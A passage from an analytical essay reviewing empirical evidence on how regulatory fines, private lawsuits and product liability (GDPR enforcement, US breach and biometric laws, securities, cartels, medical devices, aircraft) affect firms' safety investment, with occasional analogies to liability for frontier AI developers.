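In the earlier period, firms with little cash responded almost as much as firms with plenty. After 2018 the cash-rich firms doubled their response, while the response of the others barely changed. Koutroumpis and colleagues think this is because security specialists are expensive and hard to recruit. Another possible reason is that a firm with little money has less to lose from a huge fine. The difference between data-heavy firms and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the differences by cash and by age could be due to chance, given the margins of error.

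If these results are right, raising the maximum fine mainly influences firms that hold a lot of personal data, and probably has more effect on those that can afford to respond. These are roughly the firms a regulator would most like to influence, so the uneven effect is less of a drawback than it sounds. A legislator who also wants small firms to improve would get more from making modest fines more likely.

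However, the UK never really tried frequent fines. Fines and enforcement notices surged after 2015, but the country, which has millions of businesses, still averaged only about five fines a year from 2012 to 2018. Both declined once the GDPR had passed, and the ICO relied more on advice. The later period therefore combined a much larger maximum fine with a smaller chance of being fined, which resembles the policy of rare and enormous fines in Polinsky and Shavell's theory. Hiring still went up. This is some evidence against the view that companies respond mainly to the certainty of being fined, but the new duties and the pandemic make it weak.

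### Fewer new firms

The same laws seem to have made business harder for newcomers. In an average year, 12% of an industry's registered firms were new and 7% closed. After 2018, the rate of new firms in exposed industries fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to other industries, or 12% of the average. The closure rate was 0.9 points higher after the 2015 change and 0.7 points higher after 2018, or 13% and 10% of the average. The effect on new firms after 2015 was smaller and could have been due to chance.

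A start-up has to pay for much of its compliance work before it has many customers, and the 17.5 million pound maximum applies however small its turnover. Young firms also find it harder to recruit specialists, and they increased their advertising most. But the GDPR also restricts how firms may use personal data, which could put off founders whose business plans depend on using it, even without any fines. The pandemic complicates the 2020 closure figures, as it does the hiring figures.

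Whether fewer new firms is a loss depends on which firms are missing. Some may have been profitable only as long as their customers carried the risk of a breach, like the company in the earlier example that would have stopped its activity under strict liability. Others would have been careful firms that couldn't afford the paperwork, and a regulator who wants competition should care about losing those. The data on entry don't show how many of each kind are missing.

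### Collecting less data

Firms can also respond to the GDPR by collecting less data, which leaves less to steal. Researchers can observe this from outside by counting trackers, pieces of website code that record what visitors do and often send the information to other companies. Tracker counts are evidence about compliance, not security budgets, but the same 4% maximum fine applies, and the counts cover many more countries than the UK hiring study.

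Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, followed 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019. EU sites averaged 16.6 trackers before the GDPR and 22.8 after it, while non-EU sites went from 9.3 to 19.4. If EU sites had added as many trackers as non-EU sites, they would have averaged 26.7. On that basis, the GDPR left EU sites with about four fewer trackers each, or 15% fewer, than they would otherwise have had.

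Every estimate shows a reduction in trackers, but its size depends heavily on how it is measured. EU sites started with far more trackers, so it isn't obvious that without the law they would have added ten more each, as non-EU sites did. In five of the eleven earlier months that Miller and colleagues checked, the gap between the two groups already differed significantly from its level just before the law. They attribute this to chance, which seems doubtful. In a wider sample of 29,735 sites, the reduction was only about one tracker per site.

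The number of trackers that collect and share personal data fell by about two per site, but the number of advertising trackers hardly changed. Websites lose income when they remove advertising trackers, so a weak threat of fines would probably fail there first. Miller and colleagues suggest that slow and inconsistent enforcement may be one reason sites kept trackers or put them back.

In January 2019 the French regulator fined Google 50 million euros, a tiny sum for a company of its size. In *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* (2025), Miller reports that the number of trackers fell after the fine and later rebounded. If the fine caused the fall, this would be an example of short-lived general deterrence, where penalizing one firm influences others. The evidence is weak because the study's monthly averages rise from December 2018 in both groups of sites. Any fall was probably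 brief or limited to some sites, and there is no estimate of what would have happened without the fine.

Yu and colleagues visited the same popular websites from servers in ten countries and compared the 420 sites that loaded successfully everywhere. On average, a site made 4.8 tracker connections when the visitor was in Germany or Spain and 9.7 when the visitor was in one of the eight countries outside the EU. Since these were the same sites, their owners must have been treating visitors differently depending on where they were.

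They also graded each country's enforcement, and only Germany and Spain came out as high. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa have laws that, like the EU's, require consent before tracking, but little enforcement. Tracking there was roughly twice the EU level. South Korea also requires consent and enforces its law in a few prominent cases. Three quarters of its popular local sites connected to at least one tracker, but fewer than 2% showed a cookie banner. (Those sites did have few trackers each, about as many as Spanish ones.)

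This suggests that a strict rule does less without enforcement, but Yu and colleagues did not test that. The two high-enforcement countries share one set of laws, so the effect of enforcement can't be separated from that of the law's wording. Germany's data protection tradition also goes back to the 1970s. Enforcement alone doesn't explain the ranking either. California and Australia had the most tracking, and they enforce their laws more than Brazil or India do but allow tracking until the user objects.

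### Fines imposed and fines paid

The totals people quote for GDPR fines, including the 3 billion euros above, are for fines imposed. Regulators have collected far less. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission handles many of the biggest cases. It has imposed 4.04 billion euros in fines and collected about 20 million, or about 0.5%. Most of the rest is under appeal.

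Irish fines can still have more than half a percent of their intended effect, because a company may eventually have to pay a fine that is under appeal. In the earlier example, a five-year delay cut the real cost of a fine to 62% of the original sum. If the company also expects the courts to cancel four fines in ten, the expected cost falls to about 37%. Delay and appeals together remove well over half of the deterrent in this case, but delay alone would have to last 56 years to reduce it to half a percent.

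The low chance of being fined is a bigger problem. The campaign group noyb, which brings many data protection complaints, counts fines in 1.3% of the cases before European regulators. If the company in the worked example faced a case every year, with a 1.3% chance each time of the maximum 200 million fine, its expected fine would be 2.6 million a year, against 50 million for the safety programme. To make the programme worthwhile, the fine would have to be about 3.8 billion, or 77% of the company's turnover.

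That calculation is too pessimistic for some firms. Many complaints are trivial or unfounded, and a serious failure is more likely to lead to a fine than the average case. Regulators also lack resources and tend to concentrate on the biggest internet companies, as Miller notes. An internet company that handles the data of hundreds of millions of people may face a substantial chance of a fine, while a medium-sized retailer faces almost none. Frontier developers would be closer to the internet company's position.

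Defenders of the system reply that fines affect firms before they are paid, because investors react when a regulator announces them. *GDPR: Is it worth it?* (2024) cites an estimate that a fined company's share price falls by about 1% after three days, a loss far larger than the fine itself. If the company in the example were worth $20 billion and received a $20 million fine, its shareholders would lose $200 million within days. With the same delay and chance of cancellation as before, the fine alone would cost about $7.5 million in present value. At a 20% yearly chance of a fine, the expected loss is $40 million a year based on the fall in share price, compared with $1.5 million based on the fine alone.

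This would make announcements the most important part of the system, but only if the fall in the share price lasts. If the price recovers within weeks, long-term shareholders have lost little and managers can ignore the fall. Researchers disagree on whether the price does recover. The same source cites a 2019 argument that firms are unlikely to change their investment unless breaches become dramatically more expensive or regulators force them to. Nobody has traced a fall in the share price through to a security budget.

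Announcements of intended fines may also explain why UK security hiring rose while the ICO was fining so few firms. In July 2019 the ICO said it intended to fine British Airways 183 million pounds over a data breach. In October 2020 it fined the airline 20 million pounds. A firm that set its 2020 security budget at the end of 2019 had seen only the larger figure.

The other part of the reply is that the ICO often sends an enforcement notice along with a fine. The notice sets out what the firm must do or stop doing, and a firm that ignores it risks further penalties. Such an order can improve the firm's security long before anyone pays the fine. Whether it deters other firms depends on what it demands. If the regulator merely orders the company in the example to buy the missing programme, the company has still saved 50 million for every year it went undetected, and other firms will notice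 that waiting was cheaper.

The 4% limit on fines does not cap what a company can lose by obeying an order to stop a profitable practice. Along with its 1.2 billion euro fine, Meta received an order to stop sending European users' data to the United States, a practice on which much of its European business depended. Meta never had to disrupt its service to comply, because a new arrangement between the EU and the United States restored the legal basis for these transfers in July 2023, before the deadline.

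## Private lawsuits compared with public enforcement: data breaches, securities and cartels

Lawsuits could fill the gap when a regulator seldom acts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy regulator in the United States, brings only about ten privacy cases a year, according to Ormerod's *Privacy Qui Tam*. Millions of customers could in principle bring far more if legislators added a private right of action, a clause that lets individuals sue over violations of a statute. Such a clause will raise safety spending only if victims have a case worth bringing, and people whose data has leaked often don't.

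### Why stolen data makes a weak lawsuit

Suppose the 10 billion dollar accident in the worked example is the theft of 10 million customers' records, which costs each customer 1,000 dollars. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover 1,000 dollars, so the customers would have to sue as a group. Many couldn't prove a loss, because thieves may not use a stolen record for years, if ever. Those who do lose money may be unable to show which company's breach caused it, since several companies may have lost the same details.

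Ormerod describes further obstacles in US law. Many companies' terms of service require customers to arbitrate disputes privately and individually. Federal courts dismiss claims when the injury is not concrete enough, which is a common problem in privacy cases. Judges may refuse to let customers sue as a group if it is too hard to identify the group's members. Ormerod proposes letting private individuals sue on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds, which would avoid most of these obstacles.

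Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation*, studied the court records of over 230 US federal lawsuits over data breaches from 2000 to 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring, a service that warns people of suspicious activity in their name. Defendants settled 30% more often when the victims claimed a financial loss or when the court let them sue as a group.

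The result on credit monitoring suggests that companies may spend less on preventing breaches if they can reduce their liability afterwards. Suppose the company in the example has a 60% chance of having to pay in full after a breach. The safety programme then saves it 60 million dollars a year in expected damages, so it buys the programme for 50 million. If offering credit monitoring cuts the odds of paying by a factor of six, the chance falls to 20%, the programme saves only 20 million, and the company relies on cheap credit monitoring instead. This assumes that the offer itself deters lawsuits, but companies that offer monitoring may also have handled the breach better in other ways.

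### What the breach studies measured

Most research on how US firms respond to data breaches is about publicity. Between 2002 and 2018, every state passed a breach notification law, which requires firms to tell people when their data has been stolen. Supporters hoped firms would spend more on security to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing a breach.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) examines this question using records of the web server software that more than 200,000 US companies were running. Updates were usually free, but installing them took staff time, and firms with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. After California passed the first notification law in 2002, firms based there ran software that was 1.8 to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of roughly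 ten days. This is a small increase in security effort, but it may be an underestimate because the law also covered firms elsewhere that did business in California.

The California law also let customers sue a firm that hid a breach, with no cap on damages, so the estimate combines the effects of publicity and liability. The liability was for concealing a breach, so a firm with very poor security could avoid it by disclosing the breach promptly.

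Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, found that breached firms became two percentage points more likely to advertise cybersecurity jobs, with the strongest effect about three months after the announcement. Thefts of paper records had no such effect. The firms also became about two points more likely to advertise legal and public relations jobs, though heavy press coverage and online searches shifted the mix towards security jobs. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, followed 338 incidents at listed US companies and found lasting increases in operating and capital spending, along with lower earnings. Companies made new investments after data breaches, whereas ransomware attacks mostly just cost them money.

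Both studies measure how firms respond to being hacked. A hacked firm has learned that its defences were weak, and it might have hired and invested just as much even if nobody could have sued it.

The theory behind notification laws also assumes that customers will leave a careless firm. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this on Home Depot, a US home improvement chain that lost the details of 56 million payment cards in 2014. It compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles with 114 that had none. If customers were leaving, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's, where switching was easy. The estimated difference in sales was zero, but the margin of error is about 18% in either direction, so the study could have missed a substantial loss. The figures for store visits are more precise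 and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

After the breach, Home Depot warned investors about the costs of liability, litigation and repairs but did not mention lost customers, so legal costs were probably the bigger worry. Yet in 2016 it settled its customers' claims for only about 19.5 million dollars, or 35 cents a card.

Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023) comes closest to isolating the effect of a right to sue. Only some states' notification laws include this right, so Kesari compared states that adopted it with a weighted mix of states that had not. Reports of identity theft fell by 3.4% after states adopted the right to sue, and by 9.6% after states required firms to notify a state regulator as well as customers. The effect of the right to sue faded over time, and reports rose in three states.

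Better security is only one possible cause of these outcomes. Customers who hear about a theft sooner can also freeze their accounts sooner. Many of these laws let people sue only over late notice, which gives firms a reason to notify customers quickly but little reason to prevent the theft. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches between 2005 and 2019, even in states that let individuals sue. They also found no lasting fall in identity theft, using the same FTC reports as Kesari but a different method. An effect of 3.4% is small enough that the choice of method can determine whether it appears.

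None of these studies isolates the effect of a private right of action on security spending, and no other study seems to have done so. Murciano-Goroff measured security effort, but the law he studied was mainly about disclosure. Kesari isolated the right to sue, but measured identity theft. Researchers could do a better study with existing data by comparing job advertisements or server software before and after a state lets people sue over poor security.

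Since 2020, California's consumer privacy law has let people sue after some data breaches if the firm failed to take reasonable security measures. It is the only comprehensive state privacy law with a private right of action, according to IAPP's *US Data Privacy Litigation* (2025). Customers can claim statutory damages without proving a loss. The law sets these at 100 to 750 dollars per consumer per incident, according to CJAC, a California business group.

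In the worked example, 10 million customers could claim between 1 billion and 7.5 billion dollars after a breach if the company lacked the safety programme, and nothing if a court accepted the programme as reasonable security. With a 2% yearly chance of a breach, going without the programme would cost the company between 20 million and 150 million dollars a year on average. The company would buy the programme if it expected a breach to cost it more than 250 dollars per customer, which is far more than companies have paid in settlements like Home Depot's.

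### Damages under the GDPR

Article 82 of the EU's GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement the right to sue for compensation, including for distress and other non-financial harm. A firm avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled on liability for hacked data, in a case where thieves had published the data of millions of people held by Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove inadequate security, but that the organisation must prove its security was appropriate. It also held that a well-founded fear of future misuse can count as damage. The resulting rule is close to negligence with the burden of proof reversed, which removes one of the main difficulties US victims face.

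The damages are small, however. The court held in the case of the German lawyer who received unwanted leaflets that damages under Article 82 of the GDPR compensate and do not punish. Courts therefore cannot use the textbook remedy for rare lawsuits, which is to multiply the award to make up for the victims who do not sue. If one victim in ten sues, the firm pays for a tenth of the harm, and under the GDPR only fines can make up the rest.

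Strangers used Facebook's contact search to collect the details of about 533 million users, roughly six million of them in Germany. In November 2024, in a case against Facebook over the incident, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of one's data is damage in itself and suggested that 100 euros might be appropriate. If all six million German users had claimed and received that amount, Facebook's owner, Meta, would have owed 600 million euros, more than twice the 265 million that the Irish regulator fined it over the same incident. But most people don't go to court for 100 euros. An EU directive now allows consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many people at once, which could raise the share who claim.

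### Illinois and Texas

Two American states have similar rules on fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data but enforce them very differently. Facebook made the payments shown in the table over its practice of recognising faces in users' photos.

| | Illinois (2008 law) | Texas (2009 law) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can sue | Anyone whose data a firm mishandled | Only the state attorney general |
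| Sum per violation | 1,000 dollars, or 5,000 if intentional or reckless | Up to 25,000 dollars |
| First major case against a technology company | 2015 | 2022 |
| Facebook's payment | 650 million dollars | 1.4 billion dollars |

People have filed thousands of lawsuits under Illinois's biometrics law, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation*. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs need not show any harm beyond the violation. The judges reasoned that the penalties give companies "the strongest possible incentive" to prevent problems before they occur, according to the law firm Sidley (2019). The damages therefore work much like an administrative fine, except that the money goes to the people affected and their lawyers.

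It is much less clear that the incentive is to spend on security. The Illinois law requires firms to store biometric data with reasonable care, but it also requires written consent before they collect any. *Trial lawyers win, consumers & local businesses lose, law threatens helpful tech*, a study by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found that 88% of the lawsuits were disputes between employers and employees over time clocks that scan fingers or faces. An employer can avoid most such claims with a consent form, which costs almost nothing and does not make the stored data any safer. The law's supporters would answer that consent is worth protecting for its own sake, and that some employers will stop collecting fingerprints if they have to ask for consent.

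Some companies avoided the risk by not offering the product. Google's Nest cameras don't have their face recognition feature in Illinois, according to the radio station WJBC. Google's feature for matching selfies with famous paintings was also unavailable there, according to *When Do Privacy Regulations Go Too Far* in Government Technology. But Google withheld the selfie feature in Texas too, years before the Texas attorney general had sued anyone under that state's law. For that product at least, the attorney general's unused power to sue seems to have been enough to deter Google.

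Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates. This was about eight months after a judge approved the Illinois settlement and three months before Texas sued. The timing suggests that private lawsuits influenced the decision more than the Texas law did, although Facebook cited uncertainty about future regulation.

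These are anecdotes, and no study seems to have measured what either law did to firms' security spending or their handling of biometric data. A recent change in Illinois may offer the best opportunity for such a study. The fast-food chain White Castle had estimated that it could owe 17 billion dollars if each of some 9,500 employees could claim for every finger scan. In August 2024 the state's governor signed an amendment that limited claims to one per person, which at 1,000 dollars each would total 9.5 million dollars. New lawsuits under the law fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to TMA News' *Illinois' Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. Lawyers evidently respond to the size of the damages, but nobody has reported whether employers became more careless with fingerprints.

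### Securities law and how to measure a regulator

Economists have compared private and public enforcement more directly in securities law, which protects people who buy shares. They usually measure success by the size of a country's stock market, on the theory that people invest more when they are less afraid of being cheated. Market size is less closely related to safety spending than breach counts are, but the dispute over it revealed a problem that applies to any comparison of fines and lawsuits.

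For *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer asked a lawyer in each of 49 countries about the rules for selling new shares and scored the answers. A country got the top score for liability if investors only had to prove that the sales document was misleading, a third of that if they also had to prove negligence, and zero if they had to prove intent or gross negligence. The score for public enforcement depended on the regulator's legal powers, such as whether it could investigate firms and order them to change their conduct. Countries with strong disclosure and liability rules had larger stock markets, while the regulator's powers made little difference to market size. The World Bank later advised that private enforcement did more for financial markets than public enforcement.

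Jackson and Roe (2009) objected in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* that a regulator with strong legal powers may lack the staff to use them. France's regulator scored well above average for its powers but had about a third of the average budget relative to the size of the economy. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulatory staff per million people, and Spain had just over eight. When Jackson and Roe measured public enforcement by staff and budgets instead of legal powers, the result reversed. Staffing was significantly related to the size of the stock market in 19 of 20 estimates. Liability rules rarely were, and their effect was often negative. Disclosure rules still mattered about as much as public enforcement.

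The UK's data protection regulator became much stronger in 2018 as measured by its maximum fine, which rose that year, but weaker as measured by the number of fines it imposed.

Jackson and Roe's comparison is somewhat unfair to private enforcement because it measures regulators by their real resources but private enforcement by the rules on paper. A country's rules may make a claim easy to win while its courts take ten years to hear one. An even comparison would also count the lawsuits investors file and the damages they collect. This flaw matters less for the United States, where investors file many lawsuits but, as Jackson and Roe point out, the people responsible seldom pay. The company usually pays, so current shareholders end up compensating former ones.

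The direction of causation is also uncertain. Countries with large stock markets have more voters who own shares and more money for regulators, and Jackson and Roe think causation probably runs both ways. A large staff does not mean large fines either. The US and British regulators had similar resources, but the US regulator relied much more on formal penalties, and the British one more on supervision. The result therefore supports paying for competent officials more than it supports fines.

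Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, studied firms' conduct using records of the US regulator's budget and enforcement from shortly after the Second World War to 2010. When the regulator's budget grew, it took more enforcement action and firms complied better with the rules. Compliance is closer to what a safety regulator would want to know about, and the finding is consistent with Jackson and Roe's result.

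### Cartels

Cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to keep prices high, are the strongest case for lawsuits. US law lets victims claim three times their loss, whether or not the conduct was especially outrageous. By the textbook formula, tripling is correct if cartels have to pay about one time in three.

Lande and Davis (2008), in *Benefits from Private Antitrust Enforcement*, examined forty large, successful private cases under US competition law. Plaintiffs recovered a total of 18 to 19.6 billion dollars, several times what the government collected in criminal fines over the same period. Private lawyers, not officials, first uncovered almost half of the violations. In a later article, Lande and Davis concluded that private lawsuits probably deter more illegal conduct than the Justice Department's criminal prosecutions do, even after putting a money value on prison sentences.

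The study of forty private lawsuits inferred deterrence from the money paid. Nobody can count the cartels that never formed, and managers may fear a year in prison far more than any sum their company might pay. The forty cases were also chosen for their success, so they show what lawsuits can achieve at their best, not what they usually achieve. In many of them the government had investigated first, so part of the private recovery depended on its work. The cases that private lawyers started are better evidence that lawsuits added to public enforcement.

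Cartel victims are also much better placed to sue than data breach victims. Many are companies that bought millions of dollars' worth of a product, kept the invoices and know who sold it to them. Businesses that build products on a frontier AI model would be in a similar position if the model failed, although their contracts may limit what they can claim. Someone defrauded by a stranger who used the model would be in much the same position as someone whose card number was stolen in a data breach.

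## What product liability did to investment in safer products

People hurt by a product usually know what hurt them and often who made it, so they are better placed to sue than the victims of a data breach. A maker that expects such lawsuits can make the product safer, sell less of it, or keep it off the market, as Google did in Illinois with its face recognition feature. All three lower the damages the maker expects to pay, but only making the product safer involves safety spending.

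Which one the company in the worked example chooses depends on how likely it is to have to pay. Its activity brings in 120 million dollars a year before safety and accident costs. The table shows how much it has left each year, in millions of dollars, after subtracting its expected damages under strict liability and the cost of the safety programme if it buys it.

| Chance of having to pay after an accident | Left without the programme | Left with the programme | What the company does |
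| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 60 | 40 | Carries on without the programme |
| 60% | 0 | 10 | Buys the programme |
| 90% | −60 | −20 | Leaves the business |

The company buys the programme only if the chance is between 50% and 70%. As liability gets stronger, its safety spending rises from zero to 50 million and then falls back to zero.

Giving up the activity can be the right outcome, since it loses 30 million a year even with the programme once harm to others is counted. But if customers also get 80 million a year of benefit beyond the price they pay, the activity is worth 50 million a year to society. A company facing a 90% chance of paying will still give it up, because it can't collect that benefit.

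### Research spending at moderate and very high liability costs

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared the liability insurance costs of large US manufacturers in the 1980s with their research intensity (research spending as a share of sales). At low and moderate liability costs, firms with higher costs did more research and introduced more new products. At very high costs, the relationship reversed. For the average firm, liability raised research intensity by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the growing tendency of US courts at the time to hold firms liable for defective designs.

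Higher research intensity doesn't show that firms took more care, because withdrawing products can raise it too. A firm with $1 billion in sales and $50 million in research spending has an intensity of 5%. If it drops a risky product that brought in $200 million and leaves its research budget alone, the intensity rises to 6.25%. With research spending unchanged, a 13% fall in sales would produce the whole 15% increase. Even where the research budget grows, the money may go to a different product line that attracts fewer lawsuits.

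Causation could also run from innovation to liability. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) reports that industries with fast technological change or many patents have high liability costs relative to their sales. Viscusi attributes this to courts' dislike of novel technologies, but new products may also injure people in ways their makers didn't foresee. On either explanation, innovative firms would have large research budgets and large liability costs even if neither caused the other. Viscusi acknowledges that causality is hard to sort out, and emphasises that very high liability costs seem to shut research down. The average firm in the 1993 study was below that level, in the range where research spending rose with liability costs.

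### Evidence that makers took more care

Changes in state law give a better test than comparing firms at one moment. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 US states introduced or removed caps on damages for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, compared medical device patents in the same state with and without a cap, allowing for nationwide trends. Inventors applied for about 14% fewer device patents when their state had a cap, or about four fewer a year in a typical state, from a base of 28. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments didn't change, which makes it less likely that the states with caps were just becoming less inventive.

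Galasso and Luo attribute the fall to lower demand from doctors. A surgeon who fears a malpractice suit will pay for a device that makes a bad outcome less likely, and a cap on damages reduces that fear. Consistent with this explanation, the drop was concentrated in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and was small in dentistry and optics. But most of the caps covered injury lawsuits in general, so they may also have reduced what device makers expected to pay. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that liability encourages research on devices, but weaker evidence that the effect comes from doctors' liability rather than device makers'.

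The doctors resemble the travel agencies in Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, which pay more for a safer language model because they bear the cost of its mistakes. If that pattern holds, holding businesses liable for the AI they deploy would create some demand for safer models even if nobody could sue the developer. But some of the lost patents may have been for devices that protected doctors from lawsuits more than they helped patients. The caps had no clear effect on the most valuable patents, judged by how often later patents cited them.

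Publicity can have the same effect as a legal threat. In late 2009 the press reported that CT scanners had given some patients far too much radiation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared radiation devices with other medical devices before and after the reports. Makers of radiation devices developed more risk-reducing technology and released more new products. The increase in risk-reducing technology is clear evidence of more care, because it addressed the hazard that had hurt patients.

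Device makers' response to the radiation scandal is poor evidence of liability's effect, because no law had changed. Hospitals could refuse to buy a scanner with a bad reputation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides which medical devices may be sold, took much longer to approve radiation devices after the scandal, so makers may also have been responding to the regulator.

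### More safety research and fewer new products

A firm facing liability can take more care and pull back at the same time. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass lawsuits over devices, totaling about 215,000 individual cases. They compared each company's record in a product category during the lawsuits with its record in the same category at other times.

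In a year without lawsuits, the chance that a company would apply to sell a new device in one of these categories was 37%. During lawsuits it fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Rivals in the same category that weren't sued also slowed down, by about half as much. The slowdown didn't spread to other categories, and it ended around two years after the lawsuits did.

Over the same years, the sued companies filed more patents in the affected fields, and a larger share of those patents dealt with safety or product failures. The lawsuits therefore seem to have encouraged these companies if we measure research, but discouraged them if we count product launches.

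The devices they eventually launched seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices introduced during the lawsuits, and an even smaller share for those introduced afterwards. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they couldn't calculate the risk per patient. Doctors may also have stopped using the devices on their sickest patients, which would lower the share of deaths without any change in design.

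One reason for the slowdown is that plaintiffs' lawyers may present a redesign as proof that the old version was defective. Legal advisers therefore recommend caution about changing a product during a lawsuit, and a typical mass lawsuit lasts about seven years. This discourages companies from releasing fixes they have already found, and the problem would be worse for AI models, which developers update every few months. Shorter cases would help, as would a rule that a later improvement can't count as evidence of an earlier defect. US states already differ on whether it can.

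Lawsuits also depended on what the public could find out. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let makers of certain devices report problems in bulk summaries, and it did not publish the 5.8 million reports it received this way. Companies with more published reports were more likely to face lawsuits, but unpublished reports made no difference. For AI, this suggests that a public register of incidents would make liability stronger, and that a confidential one would do little for victims. Companies might report less to a public register for that reason.

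A 2008 Supreme Court ruling provides a partial test of the compliance defence, under which a firm that has met the regulator's standard can't be sued. The court held that approval under the FDA's strictest process shields a device from most state-law claims about the features the agency reviewed. Lawsuits over these devices then fell relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices. The remaining lawsuits no longer slowed new products, perhaps because they concerned manufacturing faults more than designs. These estimates cover lawsuits and product launches, not whether the protected devices became less safe.

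### Makers and suppliers that left

Some makers gave up useful products. According to Viscusi, ten of the thirteen companies that made vaccines for five serious childhood diseases left the market because of liability costs. *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989* (Viscusi, Moore and Albright, 1994) describes the end of Bendectin, then the only prescription drug the FDA had approved for morning sickness. Its maker had not lost a case when it stopped producing the drug, but it had spent almost as much on legal expenses as the drug earned in a year.

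Liability can also make a supplier leave a market, which can hurt products unrelated to the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2019) studied an example in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. Surgeons found that its implants were breaking up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had sold Vitek a plastic used in the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the plastic, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from this use. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the cases took ten years and cost more than 40 million dollars.

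DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest required implant makers to promise to cover the suppliers' legal costs and to prove they could afford to.

The economics are simple. Suppose the keenest buyer would pay 1 for a unit of plastic, and the others would pay amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. If making the plastic costs nothing and each unit brings an expected liability of *l*, the seller earns

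(*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*)

at a price of *p*. The best price is (1 + *l*)/2. Without liability the seller charges 0.5 and serves half the buyers. With *l* at 0.5 it charges 0.75 and serves a quarter of them, and once *l* reaches 1 it serves nobody. For DuPont, *l* was thousands of times the price of the plastic. Implants were also a tiny part of its business, so it lost almost nothing by leaving.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those products had caused the scandal. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others after 1990, and the gap widened each year as more suppliers left. Patenting fell more among US inventors than among foreign ones, who could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. Patents for the plastics didn't fall, because the suppliers still had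 all their other customers.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least 4.1 billion dollars a year. That estimate leaves out any benefit to patients who avoided implants that would have failed, so it isn't enough to judge whether the withdrawal did more harm than good. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

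They suggest that AI could follow the same path, since it is a new field where harm is hard to predict and many of the firms building products are start-ups that would go bankrupt if sued. A model developer that sells to thousands of small firms might refuse to serve the riskiest, such as those offering medical advice. European business groups objected more broadly that the EU's new Product Liability Directive would hold back innovation. The 1998 remedy would suit a model developer less well than it suited DuPont, which knew little about jaw joints, because a developer's training and testing largely determine how its model behaves in every product built on it.

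Withdrawal can also leave people using more dangerous products. Liability expenses for makers of small private aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, blame this for a 90% fall in sales of new planes. Pilots kept flying old ones, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also pushed some buyers towards homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Liability was probably not the only cause of the fall in sales, since the recession and high interest rates of the early 1980s would have hurt sales anyway.

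### When the user also controls the risk

In 1994 Congress exempted the makers of small aircraft from product liability claims over any plane more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this age cut-off to estimate that the exemption reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%.

According to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), the change must have come from owners and pilots, because the makers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them. Owners who could no longer count on compensation from the maker took fewer risks, and modest reductions in flying seem to explain much of the change.

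This result covers only old planes, so it isn't evidence of how liability affects the design of new ones. Makers also still sell spare parts and give maintenance advice, which gives them some influence over the old planes. Since pilots already risk their own lives in a crash, it is a little surprising that the right to sue mattered so much.

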